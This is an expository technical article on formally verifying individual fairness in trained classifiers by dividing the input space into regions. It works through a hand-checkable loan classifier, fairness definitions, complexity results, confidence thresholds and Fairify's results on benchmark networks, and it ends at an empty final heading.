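# Formal verification of fairness in trained classifiers, region by region

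## The fairness properties, the regions and the answers a verifier can give

Formal verification of fairness uses mathematical proof to check whether a trained classifier treats people alike regardless of sex, race, age or any other attribute that should not affect the outcome. A classifier is a function that takes a description of a person and returns a label, such as "approve" or "refuse". The usual audit runs the classifier on records of real people and compares the results. A verifier is a program that analyzes the classifier's arithmetic to try to prove a statement about every possible input of some kind, including descriptions the classifier has never been given.

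Urban, Christakis and colleagues wrote in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) that an earlier method with firm guarantees, for other notions of fairness, could handle networks with at most two hidden neurons. Their own tool, Libra, divided the possible inputs into regions and analysed each one separately. Biswas and Rajan in *Fairify* (2022) and Kim, Wang and Wang in *FairQuant* (2024) also divided the inputs, but used other methods of proof, because an attempt to prove a whole model fair usually fails or runs out of time. The result is a list of regions with an answer for each.

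### A loan classifier small enough to check by hand

Imagine a lender whose classifier reads four attributes of an applicant:

- income, in whole thousands of dollars a year, from 1 to 100
- education, from 0 to 4, where 3 and 4 mean a degree
- occupation, with 1 for office work, 2 for sales, 3 for manual work and 4 for the professions
- sex, with 0 for women and 1 for men

Sex is the protected attribute, the input that should not change the decision. An applicant's counterpart is the same person with only the protected attribute changed. For example, the counterpart of a saleswoman who earns $50,000 is a salesman with the same income and education. If race were the protected attribute, each applicant would have several counterparts. The input domain is the set of all combinations of attribute values, here 100 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 4,000 applicants, or 2,000 pairs of counterparts. A region is any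 part of that domain, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each attribute.

The classifier itself is a neural network with a single hidden neuron, h:

h = max(0, 12·sex − 4·education)

score = income + 5·education − 60 + h

It approves the loan when the score is above zero. The function max(0, z) is called ReLU, and a ReLU network consists of layers of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of earlier values and replaces it with zero if it is negative. A neuron is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. The neuron h is off for everyone with a degree. Among people without one, it is on for men and off for women. It is therefore unstable, meaning on for some inputs and off for others, in any region that includes both men and women without degrees. Unstable neurons make proofs take more computation because the verifier has to consider two cases for each one. The 25 networks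 on which Biswas and Rajan evaluated Fairify have between 10 and 318 neurons. The other common type of model in this literature, the tree ensemble, adds up the outputs of many decision trees. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) formalizes how this divides the input domain into non-overlapping boxes, each with one constant prediction.

The lender's neuron in effect gives a bonus to men with little schooling. At education 0, a woman needs an income above 60 and a man needs one above 48. The limits are 55 and 47 at education 1, and 50 and 46 at education 2. For applicants with a degree, the limit is the same for both sexes. Across all four occupations, the woman and the man receive different labels in 96 of the 2,000 pairs (4.8%), because their income falls between the two limits.

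### Three definitions of fairness

Write X for the input domain, P for the set of protected attributes and f for the classifier. Individual fairness, in the sense that most verifiers use, is the statement:

for all x, x′ in X: if xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every attribute i outside P, and xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ for some j in P, then f(x) = f(x′)

This means that every person gets the same label as each of their counterparts. Urban and colleagues call this causal fairness, and other papers call it dependency fairness. The lender's classifier violates it because the saleswoman on 50 with education 2 scores exactly zero, which means refusal, while her counterpart scores 4.

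Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a broader version of this idea earlier, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), where a classifier should treat similar people similarly. They assumed a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 that measures how much two people differ for the task, and required that the classifier's probabilities of each outcome for x and y differ by no more than d(x, y). Defining such a distance is hard, and verifiers mostly avoid it by setting the distance between counterparts to zero and placing no constraint on other pairs.

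A stricter version, ε-fairness, brings some of those other pairs back in:

for all x, x′ in X: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i outside P, and xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ for some j in P, then f(x) = f(x′)

Each εᵢ is a small tolerance, for instance five years of age. A classifier that satisfies ε-fairness also satisfies individual fairness, but not the other way round. With a tolerance of 1 on income, the lender's classifier must give the same label to a woman with a degree (education 3) and an income of 45 as to a man with a degree and an income of 46, yet it refuses her and approves him. The difference comes from income rather than sex, since a woman on 46 would also get the loan. Zhao and colleagues point out that such cases are unavoidable when a decision depends on a continuous attribute, because some two people will fall just on either side of the decision boundary. Their remedy, taken from earlier work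 on neural networks, is to add a condition to the formula so that it applies only when the classifier's confidence in its label for x exceeds a threshold κ. This excludes people near the boundary, for whom confidence is low.

Group fairness is the equality of some rate between groups in a population, in its simplest form

Pr(f(x) = approve | sex = 0) = Pr(f(x) = approve | sex = 1)

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists other rates to compare between groups, such as the share of creditworthy applicants whom the classifier approves. Calculating any of these rates requires knowing the population, including how many women and men there are at each income, whereas individual fairness depends only on the classifier and its domain. A classifier can also satisfy one kind of fairness and not the other. The lender applies one rule to everybody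 with a degree, but if women with degrees earn less than men with degrees, a smaller share of the women will get loans. Conversely, a classifier that treats as many men as women unfairly can have equal approval rates, which Biswas and Rajan give as a reason to verify individual fairness instead.

### One person, one region, the whole domain

A claim of individual fairness can cover a single applicant, everyone in a region, or the entire input domain. Kim and colleagues define fairness separately for one input and for the domain, and the first is far easier to check. If the protected attribute has two values, checking one applicant only requires running the classifier twice, once with each value.

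Proof becomes useful for a single person once ε is above zero, because the certificate must then cover a small box of similar people around that person. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) produce such certificates in *NNV3*, a general toolkit for verifying neural networks. They used the Adult data, a standard set of US census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000. When only the protected attribute could change, the tool certified 89% of sampled people for one small network and 87% for a somewhat larger one. When the other attributes could also change by up to 0.10, the figures fell to 22% and 27%, and the time per person on the larger network rose from under a second to 99 seconds. These percentages apply only to the sample, so a person outside it and outside the small boxes around its members has no certificate.

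Claims about regions are the main business of this literature, and they can answer questions that people actually ask. Take "is the model fair to sales workers with a degree?" For the lender's classifier it becomes a box of limits:

1 ≤ income ≤ 100, 3 ≤ education ≤ 4, 2 ≤ occupation ≤ 2, 0 ≤ sex ≤ 1

Biswas and Rajan call this targeted fairness, meaning individual fairness for all inputs that satisfy lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each attribute i. Their example is a loan model's treatment of people with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week in sales. Urban and colleagues use Libra for similar queries, such as whether there is race bias among people under 25. The protected attribute keeps its full range in every such box, because otherwise there would be no counterparts to compare. A box can only express unbroken ranges. A question about office and manual workers (codes 1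 and 3) needs two boxes, because a single box from 1 to 3 would also include sales (code 2).

The box for sales workers with a degree holds 200 pairs, a tenth of the lender's domain. Inside it h is always zero, so the score is income + 5·education − 60. Sex does not appear in this formula, so both members of every pair in the box receive the same label. This argument is a certificate, a proof that the property holds for every input in a stated region.

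Dividing the inputs into boxes takes more care with ε-fairness, because a woman near the edge of one box may be similar to a man just across the border in the next. Biswas and Rajan's algorithm therefore does not divide the range of any attribute that has a tolerance.

### What a verifier can answer

Fairify uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to look in each region for a person and a counterpart who get different labels. Such a pair breaks the fairness rule and is called a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the region gets a certificate. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown". A counterexample in any region shows that the whole model is unfair, but the model gets a certificate only if every region has one.

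FairQuant instead certifies a region as fair, proves that every pair in it is treated unfairly, or leaves it undecided. A proof of unfairness for the whole region is much stronger than a counterexample, which shows only one unfair pair. For example, the lender's applicants without a degree and with an income of 49 or 50 form a region of 24 pairs, and in all 24 the man gets the loan and the woman does not.

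A single counterexample doesn't settle whether the rest of its region is fair. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a toy hiring network that reads an interview score, sex and years of experience, with 30 pairs to check. Their method, FairQuant, certifies the 12 pairs with a score of 4 or 5, then the six with a score of 3. Among the remaining 12, a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience gets a positive answer and her male counterpart a negative one. With the same score and five years of experience, both get a negative answer, which is fair by the definition. FairQuant therefore still counts a region as undecided after finding a counterexample there. Zhao and colleagues likewise complain that developers learn very little from verifiers that stop at the first counterexample, because most models in the published benchmarks are unfair somewhere. Fairify's results support this,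 since all 19 networks on which it reached a verdict within half an hour had at least one counterexample.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every "fair" answer it gives is true. It is complete if it settles every question, given enough time. A certificate is worth having only if the verifier is sound, and most tools keep soundness but sacrifice completeness for speed.

The lender's classifier shows how a sound verifier can fail to prove something true. Among people with a degree and an income between 41 and 45, the classifier refuses everyone at education 3 and approves everyone at education 4, regardless of sex, so the region is fair. Suppose a verifier calculates only the range of scores for each sex. Both ranges run from −4 to 5 and include refusals and approvals, so the verifier cannot rule out a woman who scores −4 while her male counterpart scores 5. The ranges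 give an over-approximation, a set of possible outputs that contains all the real ones and some that never occur, and the verifier must answer "unknown". Splitting the region by education lets it prove fairness, because the scores run from −4 to 0 at education 3, where everyone is refused a loan, and from 1 to 5 at education 4, where everyone receives one.

A complete verifier can answer every question only if it has enough time, and in practice it can time out. Tumlin and colleagues ran an exact and an approximate method on 20 questions about ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that is a common benchmark but unrelated to fairness. The exact method proved the property in 8 cases, refuted it in 3 and hit the 15-minute limit in the other 9. The approximate method proved 10, refuted 3 and returned "unknown" on 7, averaging less than a second per question.

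Urban and colleagues prove that Libra is sound, meaning that if it finds no bias, the network is fair, but only over the part of the input domain that the analysis completed. Their proof also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round, and a guarantee for rounded arithmetic needs different components.

### Coverage and certified share

Suppose a verifier checks the lender's domain in four regions and runs out of time on one of them, though any real tool would handle a network this small in an instant. The last column gives the true number of unfair pairs, which a user would not normally know.

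| Region | Pairs | Share of domain | Answer | Unfair pairs in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, any income | 800 | 40.0% | Proved fair | 0 |
| No degree, income 1–48 | 576 | 28.8% | Unknown, out of time | 12 |
| No degree, income 49–50 | 24 | 1.2% | Proved unfair for every pair | 24 |
| No degree, income 51–100 | 600 | 30.0% | Counterexample found | 60 |

Coverage is the share of the input domain for which the tool finished its analysis, whatever the answer. Here it is 40.0 + 1.2 + 30.0 = 71.2%. The certified share, the part proved fair, is 40%. The undecided share, the part proved neither fair nor unfair, is 58.8%. It includes the region with the counterexample and the region where the tool ran out of time. Strictly, the counterexample pair should be subtracted, since it is proved unfair.

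The classifier treats 95.2% of the pairs fairly, so the certified share of 40% is a correct lower bound but a poor estimate. Kim and colleagues prove that FairQuant's percentages are always lower bounds on the fair and unfair shares.

Coverage can be high whether a verifier certifies nearly all of a network's regions as fair or very few. Biswas and Rajan used Fairify to analyse two small networks trained on German credit data, with sex as the protected attribute, and reached 100% coverage on both. Fairify proved one network fair in 199 of 201 regions and the other in 6 of 201.

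Urban and colleagues give a credit example in which the network takes only the requested amount and the applicant's age as inputs, with age as the protected attribute. Libra leaves out the largest amounts because they would take too much computation to analyse, so it covers 75% of the domain. It finds bias over 21% of the domain, and since the analysis is exact where it was completed, the other 54% is fair. They draw no conclusion about the remaining quarter. Their percentages, like those in the table, give every combination of attributes equal weight, although Libra can also weight combinations by how common they are. The weighting matters because a domain includes some very unusual people, such as the pair of 89-year-olds working 59 hours a week in one of Biswas and Rajan's counterexamples.

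### Proof and testing

Testing would settle the lender's case completely, since a computer can quickly run 2,000 comparisons. Real domains are too large to test exhaustively. Biswas and Rajan's analysis of a census-income network covers 16,000 regions, and the one where they found the 89-year-olds has limits on 13 attributes that allow about 176 billion combinations of whole-number values.

A tester checks only a sample of pairs and can miss violations. Someone who draws 50 random pairs from the lender's domain has roughly one chance in twelve of seeing no violation, even though nearly 5% of the pairs are unfair. If only one pair in a million were unfair, a test of 10,000 random pairs would find no violation 99 times in 100. Testing can therefore find violations but never rule them out. A violation found by testing is as reliable as one found by a solver, because anyone can run the classifier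 on the two applicants and see the different labels.

Researchers often use both proofs and testing. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), on training provably fair networks, reports proofs over the entire input space, then a test that changes the protected attribute of each person in a held-out dataset. The test allows a comparison with training methods that don't provide such proofs. HyFair, the tool in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025), uses solvers to certify individual fairness where no counterexample exists, and random search to find severe violations that would take the solvers too much computation to reach.

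## Why a proof for the whole model is hard, and what dividing the input space changes

A counterexample to individual fairness consists of two people, so a verifier has to reason about two runs of the classifier together. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) call this kind of requirement a 2-safety property in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. The standard way to check a 2-safety property is to encode two copies of the network.

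### Two copies of the network

The first copy reads a person x and computes a score y. The second copy has the same weights, reads x′ and computes y′. Biswas and Rajan ask a solver for a counterexample, that is, for values that meet four conditions:

- every attribute of x and x′ lies within its limits
- x and x′ agree on every unprotected attribute
- x and x′ differ on the protected attribute
- y and y′ fall on opposite sides of the approval limit

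The ReLU neurons make the search hard. Once a verifier fixes each neuron as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a linear program can quickly check whether the four conditions have a solution. But each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases for one copy of the network, so n unstable neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases for one copy and 4ⁿ for the pair. If all ten neurons in the smallest of Fairify's benchmark networks were unstable, the pair would have about a million cases. For the largest network, with 318 neurons, the number would have 192 digits.

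The lender's classifier has one neuron and can be done by hand. Let the first copy read a woman, for whom the neuron is always off, and the second her male counterpart. That leaves two cases:

- His neuron is off. Both scores equal income + 5·education − 60, so they cannot fall on opposite sides of zero.
- His neuron is on. His score is income + education − 48, and a counterexample needs income + education > 48 together with income + 5·education ≤ 60. An income of 50 and education 2 satisfy both, which is the saleswoman's case again.

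Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used *Reluplex*, an early solver for ReLU networks, to check global robustness, which requires that no small change to any input changes the output much. The check used two copies of the network side by side. This doubled the number of ReLU nodes, and the search could no longer stay close to one chosen input. They managed such proofs only on small networks.

Individual fairness is somewhat easier to verify than that, because the two copies share every input except the protected one. Under ε-fairness, x′ can also differ from x in the other inputs, within the tolerances, which nearly doubles the number of unknowns.

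### NP-completeness and what it means for a given model

NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked fast, meaning in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

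Katz and colleagues argued that ReLU verification is NP-complete. Their question was whether a given network has an input that meets one list of linear conditions and produces an output that meets another. They showed how to turn a classic NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Each variable becomes an input that is 0 or 1, and each clause becomes

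1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

where each q is an input or one minus an input. The result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Adding up the clauses gives the full count only if some choice of inputs satisfies the whole formula.

The proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired. A network accepts any real number, so the construction needs a part that forces each input to be 0 or 1, and the part that Katz and colleagues used let every value between 0 and 1 through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

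max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also showed that simpler networks don't escape the result. The problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output, and even when every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

These proofs concern verification in general, which leaves open the possibility that fairness is an easy special case. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, ruled that out for ReLU networks. The proof starts from a network g that is zero everywhere if a 3-SAT formula has no solution and reaches 1 somewhere if it has one. It then adds a protected attribute t between 0 and 1, with 1 − t as its counterpart, and compares two outputs:

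o₁ = 1 and o₂ = 2 − 2·max(0, g + t − 1)

If the formula has no solution, o₂ is always 2 and everyone gets the second label. If it has a solution, some input makes g = 1. For that input, o₂ drops to 0 at t = 1 and the person gets the first label, while the counterpart at t = 0 gets the second. The network is therefore unfair exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast way to certify every ReLU network would also give a fast way to solve every 3-SAT formula. Proving fairness is co-NP-complete, and finding a counterexample is NP-complete.

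The theorems rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network, unless P = NP. They don't apply to a verifier that may answer "unknown", and they don't determine how long a particular bank's network will take to verify. Katz and colleagues' experiments went far better than the worst case. Their aircraft networks had 300 ReLU nodes each, so a naive search could face 2³⁰⁰ cases. Proving one property on 41 of these networks took about 1.5 million case splits in total, but the solver timed out on four others.

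Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that verification can remain hard after a little random noise is added to every weight and bias of a worst-case network. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network, even among networks with one hidden layer. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on exact coincidences between weights, which training might never produce. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, but there is practical evidence that they are. According to *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025), verifiers usually fail on networks with more than 1,000 neurons.

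### Why only a constant classifier is ε-fair everywhere

ε-fairness over a whole domain has a further problem that more computing power cannot solve. The point that Zhao and colleagues make about pairs at the decision boundary has a far-reaching consequence: if every unprotected attribute is continuous and has a tolerance above zero, the only ε-fair classifiers are those that give everybody the same label.

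Suppose that a classifier is ε-fair, and pick any woman and any man. Call her unprotected attributes u and his v. Draw a straight line from u to v and divide it into N equal steps, with N large enough that no attribute changes by more than its tolerance in one step:

N ≥ |uᵢ − vᵢ| / εᵢ for every unprotected attribute i

We can now move along the line, switching sex at every step. Each person differs in sex from the one before and is within the tolerances on everything else, so ε-fairness requires both to get the same label, and the label never changes along the way. If we reach v with the wrong sex, one more step that changes only sex corrects this. The woman and the man therefore get the same label, and the same argument applies to any other pair.

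A smaller ε makes the walk longer but doesn't prevent it. Whole-number attributes don't prevent it either if the tolerance is at least the gap between neighboring values. With a tolerance of 1 on income, a woman with an income of 1 is linked to a man with an income of 100 in 99 steps, through a man with 2, a woman with 3 and so on.

An attribute with no tolerance, such as occupation, does block the walk, because no step may change it. If only income had a tolerance, an ε-fair lender could let its decisions depend on education and occupation but not on income at all, which is absurd for a loan. Athavale and colleagues criticize Fairify and a similar tool for this reason. Under the tools' definition, a network can pass only if its label changes with categorical attributes alone.

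The same argument applies within a single region. An ε-fairness certificate for a region proves that any two people in it with the same values on the attributes without a tolerance get the same label. A region therefore cannot have a certificate if changing only a person's income or age can move them across the decision boundary within that region.

### The confidence threshold

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues borrowed, the confidence threshold κ, comes from Athavale and colleagues. Their networks end in a softmax layer, which turns the scores for the labels into probabilities that add up to one. The confidence of a decision, conf, is the largest of these probabilities. A classifier passes at threshold κ and tolerance ε if

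for all x, x′: if cond(x, x′, ε) and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

Here cond means that x and x′ differ on the protected attribute and differ by no more than the tolerances on the other attributes, and class returns the most probable label. Two neighbors on the walk may now get different labels if neither decision has confidence above κ, so the label can change on the way from the woman to the man.

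With two labels, confidence exceeds κ exactly when the gap between the two scores exceeds ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is about 1.1 for κ = 0.75. If the lender's score is this gap, κ = 0.75 exempts everyone within 1.1 points of the approval limit. If income has a tolerance of 1, applicants with a degree then pass, because the only similar pairs with different labels score 0 and 1. Applicants without a degree still fail, because the men's bonus of up to 12 points means that a man can be confidently approved while a similar woman is refused. In this example, κ separates the unavoidable borderline cases from the effect of sex.

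To check the formula, Athavale and colleagues combine two copies of the network into one "product" network and pass it to Marabou, a solver for ReLU networks. Marabou handles only functions made of straight pieces, which softmax is not, so they approximate it with maximums and a 35-piece version of the S-shaped sigmoid curve. For a network with n labels and a sigmoid error of at most δ, the approximate confidence is off by no more than

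b = (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

If the approximate network passes at κ − b and its confidence is above one half, the real network passes at κ. The first term of b is zero for two labels, about 0.17 for three, and keeps growing as labels are added, which limits the method to networks with few labels.

The trained networks had up to 50 neurons. The one for German credit data, with two labels, was proved fair with respect to both sex and age at κ = 0.5. The higher of two probabilities is never below one half, so that threshold excludes almost nobody from the guarantee. A three-label network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that criminal defendants reoffend, did worse. With sex as the protected attribute, the solver found counterexamples at every threshold. With ethnicity, it found them at 0.5 and 0.99 and proved fairness at 0.999. Approximation error makes the counterexample at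 0.99 harder to interpret, and the actual network's confidence on it was 0.969. With respect to ethnicity, the network is therefore fair above 0.999, unfair below 0.969, and undecided in between. A guarantee that starts at 99.9% confidence may cover very few real defendants.

The chain argument also gives reason to doubt some of the good results. Athavale and colleagues report that their network for the Adult census data is globally robust at thresholds above 0.5. A threshold that low exempts few people, which suggests that the network gives nearly everyone in the same categories the same label. Its 77% accuracy is consistent with this, since about three quarters of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, and a network that always predicted that outcome would be about as accurate.

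As Athavale and colleagues acknowledge, a network that is never confident would pass at a high threshold even if it were unfair. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) added a check against this in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*. They trained networks made of logic gates instead of neurons, which a solver for true-or-false formulas can handle directly. For each network, they searched for the smallest κ, to within 0.05, at which it is fair, then confirmed that at least one input has a confidence above that κ. Requiring only one input is a weak test, and the share of applicants above the threshold would be more informative.

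A threshold is justified only as a remedy for the side effects of ε. Kresse and colleagues set ε to zero in their fairness tests, so they compared exact counterparts, and the borderline problem does not arise. Without that problem, a threshold only lets unfair decisions about borderline applicants pass. If the lender gave men one extra point instead of up to 12, some women would be refused only because of their sex. The lender would still pass a test of exact counterparts with κ = 0.75, because all those decisions are within 1.1 points of the limit.

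### When certificates add up

When exact counterparts differ only in the protected attribute, certificates for separate regions can be combined. Suppose the regions cover the domain and each keeps the full range of the protected attribute. A person and their counterpart then always fall in the same region, so if every region has a certificate, no unfair pair can exist and the whole model is fair. If only some regions have certificates, the model is still proved fair on their union, and their shares of the domain can be added as long as the regions don't overlap.

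Separate regions for women and men would each get a certificate immediately, but the certificates would prove nothing about fairness because neither region contains a pair of counterparts. With ε-fairness, even regions that keep the full range of the protected attribute can mislead, because similar people may fall on different sides of a border. Suppose we split the lender's applicants at education 3 between incomes of 45 and 46, with a tolerance of 1 on income. Everyone in the lower region is refused and everyone in the upper region is approved, so both regions are ε-fair. But the woman with an income of 45 and the man with an income of 46 get different labels, and neither certificate covers that pair.

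Fairify avoids this error by never dividing an attribute that has a tolerance, but the more attributes have one, the fewer remain to divide. Neighboring regions can instead overlap by the width of the tolerance, so that every similar pair lies inside at least one region. If the lower region in the example runs from 1 to 46 and the upper one from 46 to 100, the pair with values 45 and 46 falls in the lower region, which then correctly fails. Overlaps repeat some work, and the shares of overlapping regions can't simply be added. The chain argument also still applies, so at least one region will fail if the label depends on an attribute with a tolerance, however the regions are drawn. A confidence threshold doesn't solve the border problem, because a confident decision about x can still conflict with one about x′ across the border.

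### What division gains and what it costs

Sälzer and Lange proved that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, because the exponential growth comes only from choosing whether each neuron is on or off. Small regions help because a neuron that is always on or always off within a region requires no choice there. Splitting the lender's domain between education 2 and 3 fixes the state of its only neuron within each region, in both copies of the network, so each region has a single case.

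In larger networks the gain has to outweigh the number of regions. Cutting each of d attributes into k parts gives kᵈ regions. If a network has n unstable neurons in the whole domain and m in each region, the worst-case count falls from 4ⁿ to kᵈ·4ᵐ, which is an improvement only if

n − m > ½·d·log₂ k

For a network with 12 unprotected attributes, the figures are:

| Parts per attribute (k) | Regions (k¹²) | Neurons that must become stable in each region to avoid adding cases |
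|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 6 |
| 3 | 531,441 | 10 |
| 5 | about 244 million | 14 |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 20 |

A network with 40 unstable neurons has up to 4⁴⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ cases. If halving every attribute's range creates 4,096 regions with 25 unstable neurons each, the total drops to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, roughly 260,000 times fewer. If 36 neurons stay unstable in each region, the total rises to sixteen times the original.

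Whether a cut stabilizes a neuron depends on how much weight the neuron gives each attribute. A neuron in the first hidden layer might, for example, give equal weight to 12 attributes with the same range and switch on at the middle of the domain. After every attribute has been halved, this neuron is stable in only two of the 4,096 regions, the one where all 12 attributes are low and the one where all 12 are high. Cutting each attribute into ten parts instead creates a trillion regions, and the neuron is still unstable in about 42% of them. A neuron that depends mainly on one attribute, like the lender's, is far easier to stabilize if the verifier cuts that attribute.

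A cleverer scheme can do better than an even grid, but any general method has a limit. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied how the difficulty grows with the number of inputs, d. A network with h hidden layers of at most n neurons each divides its input space into at most on the order of n^(h·d) pieces, and is linear on each piece. With 13 inputs and one layer of 100 neurons, there are at most about 8 × 10¹⁵ pieces, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of neurons being on or off. But Froese and colleagues proved that, under the common assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, checking the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible general method, so the number of inputs stays in the exponent of the running time.

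Practical tools limit the number of regions by dividing some attributes more finely than others. Fairify divides an attribute only if its range exceeds a maximum size, which Biswas and Rajan set to 10 for the census data and 100 for the German credit data. Attributes with shorter ranges stay whole, so the input space for the credit networks has only 201 regions. Regions that contain a decision boundary can stay hard to verify however small they get, particularly for methods that compute bounds on the outputs.

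Division has two advantages that don't depend on unstable neurons. The regions are independent, so many processors can check them at once. And a run that stops early still leaves valid certificates and counterexamples for the regions it finished, whereas an unfinished proof for the whole model gives no usable result. Biswas and Rajan shuffle the regions first, so that a run that hits its time limit has sampled different parts of the domain instead of just one.

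Given up to 30 hours per network, the solver settled only one of the 25 networks without dividing the domain. Dividing the domain without simplifying the networks brought no improvement. Before calling the solver on a region, Fairify therefore also removes the neurons that it can prove are always off in that region.

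## Exact proofs by constraint solvers

After Fairify removes the neurons that stay off in a region, it passes the rest of the network to Z3, a general-purpose SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) constraint solver. Z3 can handle arithmetic conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". It uses the network's actual weights and considers both states of every unstable neuron, so its answers are exact.

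### Turning a network into a query

A counterexample needs two scores, y and y′, on opposite sides of the approval limit. The benchmark networks end in a sigmoid, a curve that turns the score into a probability, and curves are hard for a solver. Biswas and Rajan avoid the curve, because the probability is above one half exactly when the score is above zero. The condition on the outputs becomes

(y < 0 and y′ > 0) or (y > 0 and y′ < 0)

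This misses only pairs in which one score is exactly zero, such as the lender's saleswoman, who scores 0, and her counterpart, who scores 4. Exact zeros are rare in a network whose weights have many decimals.

Fairify sets its grid of regions before analyzing the network, so its cuts may not help stabilize neurons. With a maximum size of 10, it would cut the lender's income range into ten pieces and leave education whole. Only a cut in education can stabilize the lender's neuron, so the neuron would stay unstable in all ten regions. With only one unstable neuron, the solver would still easily certify eight regions and find counterexamples in the other two, which cover incomes from 41 to 60.

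### Removing neurons that are always off

For each region, Fairify calculates the highest value that a neuron's weighted sum could reach:

upper limit = Σ (positive weight × upper limit of its input) + Σ (negative weight × lower limit of its input) + bias

If the upper limit is zero or less, the neuron is off for everyone in the region, and Fairify deletes it without changing any decision. A similar sum gives the lower limit. If that is zero or more, Fairify keeps the neuron but drops the max(0, ·), leaving a linear formula. It then runs a small solver query on each neuron still in doubt, using only the limits from the previous layer.

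In the region of sales workers with a degree, the sum in the lender's neuron is at most 12·1 − 4·3 = 0, so Fairify deletes the neuron. The score then no longer depends on sex, so the solver can certify the region at once.

On the bank marketing networks, this step removed between 76% and 96% of the neurons in an average region. It removed only 11% to 29% on five census networks of up to 11 layers from the research on Libra. Interval limits tend to get looser with every layer, so they rarely prove that a neuron deep in the network is off. A census network with 45 neurons in 11 layers kept about 32 per region, which made it harder to verify than a bank network with 117 neurons in three layers that shrank to about five.

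### One region of the census data

The counterexample with the two 89-year-olds comes from AC3, a census network with 71 neurons. Their region has these limits:

- age from 80 to 89
- 51 to 60 hours of work a week
- education level from 11 to 16
- capital gain from 10 to 19 and capital loss from 0 to 9
- education codes 0 to 9, occupation codes 0 to 9 and country codes 30 to 39
- any work class, marital status, relationship, race and sex

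Fairify removed 86% of the neurons for this region, and the solver found the pair after 21 seconds.

Biswas and Rajan write that the two people differ in race, but the two lists of values differ only in the ninth position, which is sex in the usual order of the census data. Documentation for another verification toolkit, VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, also gives gender as column 9. The example probably comes from one of Biswas and Rajan's runs with sex as the protected attribute. They also call the two outcomes good and bad credit, though the network predicts income. Neither discrepancy changes the verdict on AC3, because the two people still get different labels.

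### Results on 25 networks

Fairify had 30 minutes for each network and 100 seconds for each solver call. It found counterexamples to fairness in 19 of the 25 networks but proved none fair as a whole. Z3 alone reached a verdict on one network in 30 hours. The regional results are a better measure of Fairify's ability to prove fairness.

Across all 25 networks, Fairify processed 3,020 regions. It certified 1,735, found counterexamples in 1,151 and left 134 unknown. The share of the grid it processed varied greatly between networks, as this selection shows. Coverage is the share of regions with an answer.

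| Network | Neurons | Regions in grid | Certified | Counterexample | Unknown | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM6 (bank marketing) | 35 | 510 | 354 | 156 | 0 | 100% |
| GC4 (German credit) | 24 | 201 | 199 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| BM4 (bank marketing) | 318 | 510 | 30 | 1 | 6 | 6.1% |
| AC9 (census) | 12 | 16,000 | 342 | 399 | 0 | 4.6% |
| AC6 (census) | 45 | 16,000 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 0.07% |
| AC11 (census) | 40 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0% |

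Eight of the 12 census networks had coverage below 0.1%. Fairify averaged 100 seconds per region on AC6, and at that rate a single processor would need 19 days for the full grid.

Because the grid alone had brought no improvement, Biswas and Rajan conclude that the difficulty comes from the network's structure rather than the size of the input domain. The calculated limits help by identifying in advance which neurons the solver can ignore.

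Doubling both time limits and making the regions smaller produced verdicts for three of the six networks that had none, again all counterexamples. On harder questions, Fairify reached verdicts within an hour for 21 or 22 of the 25 networks, depending on the question. Some of these questions allowed the two people to differ in marital status as well, or by a few years in age. Others covered only a group, such as people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. These verdicts were also all counterexamples, but some networks were fair in nearly every region. For foreign workers who borrow to pay for education, Fairify certified GC4 as fair in 13,363 of the 13,426 regions it checked.

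### Certificates for an altered network

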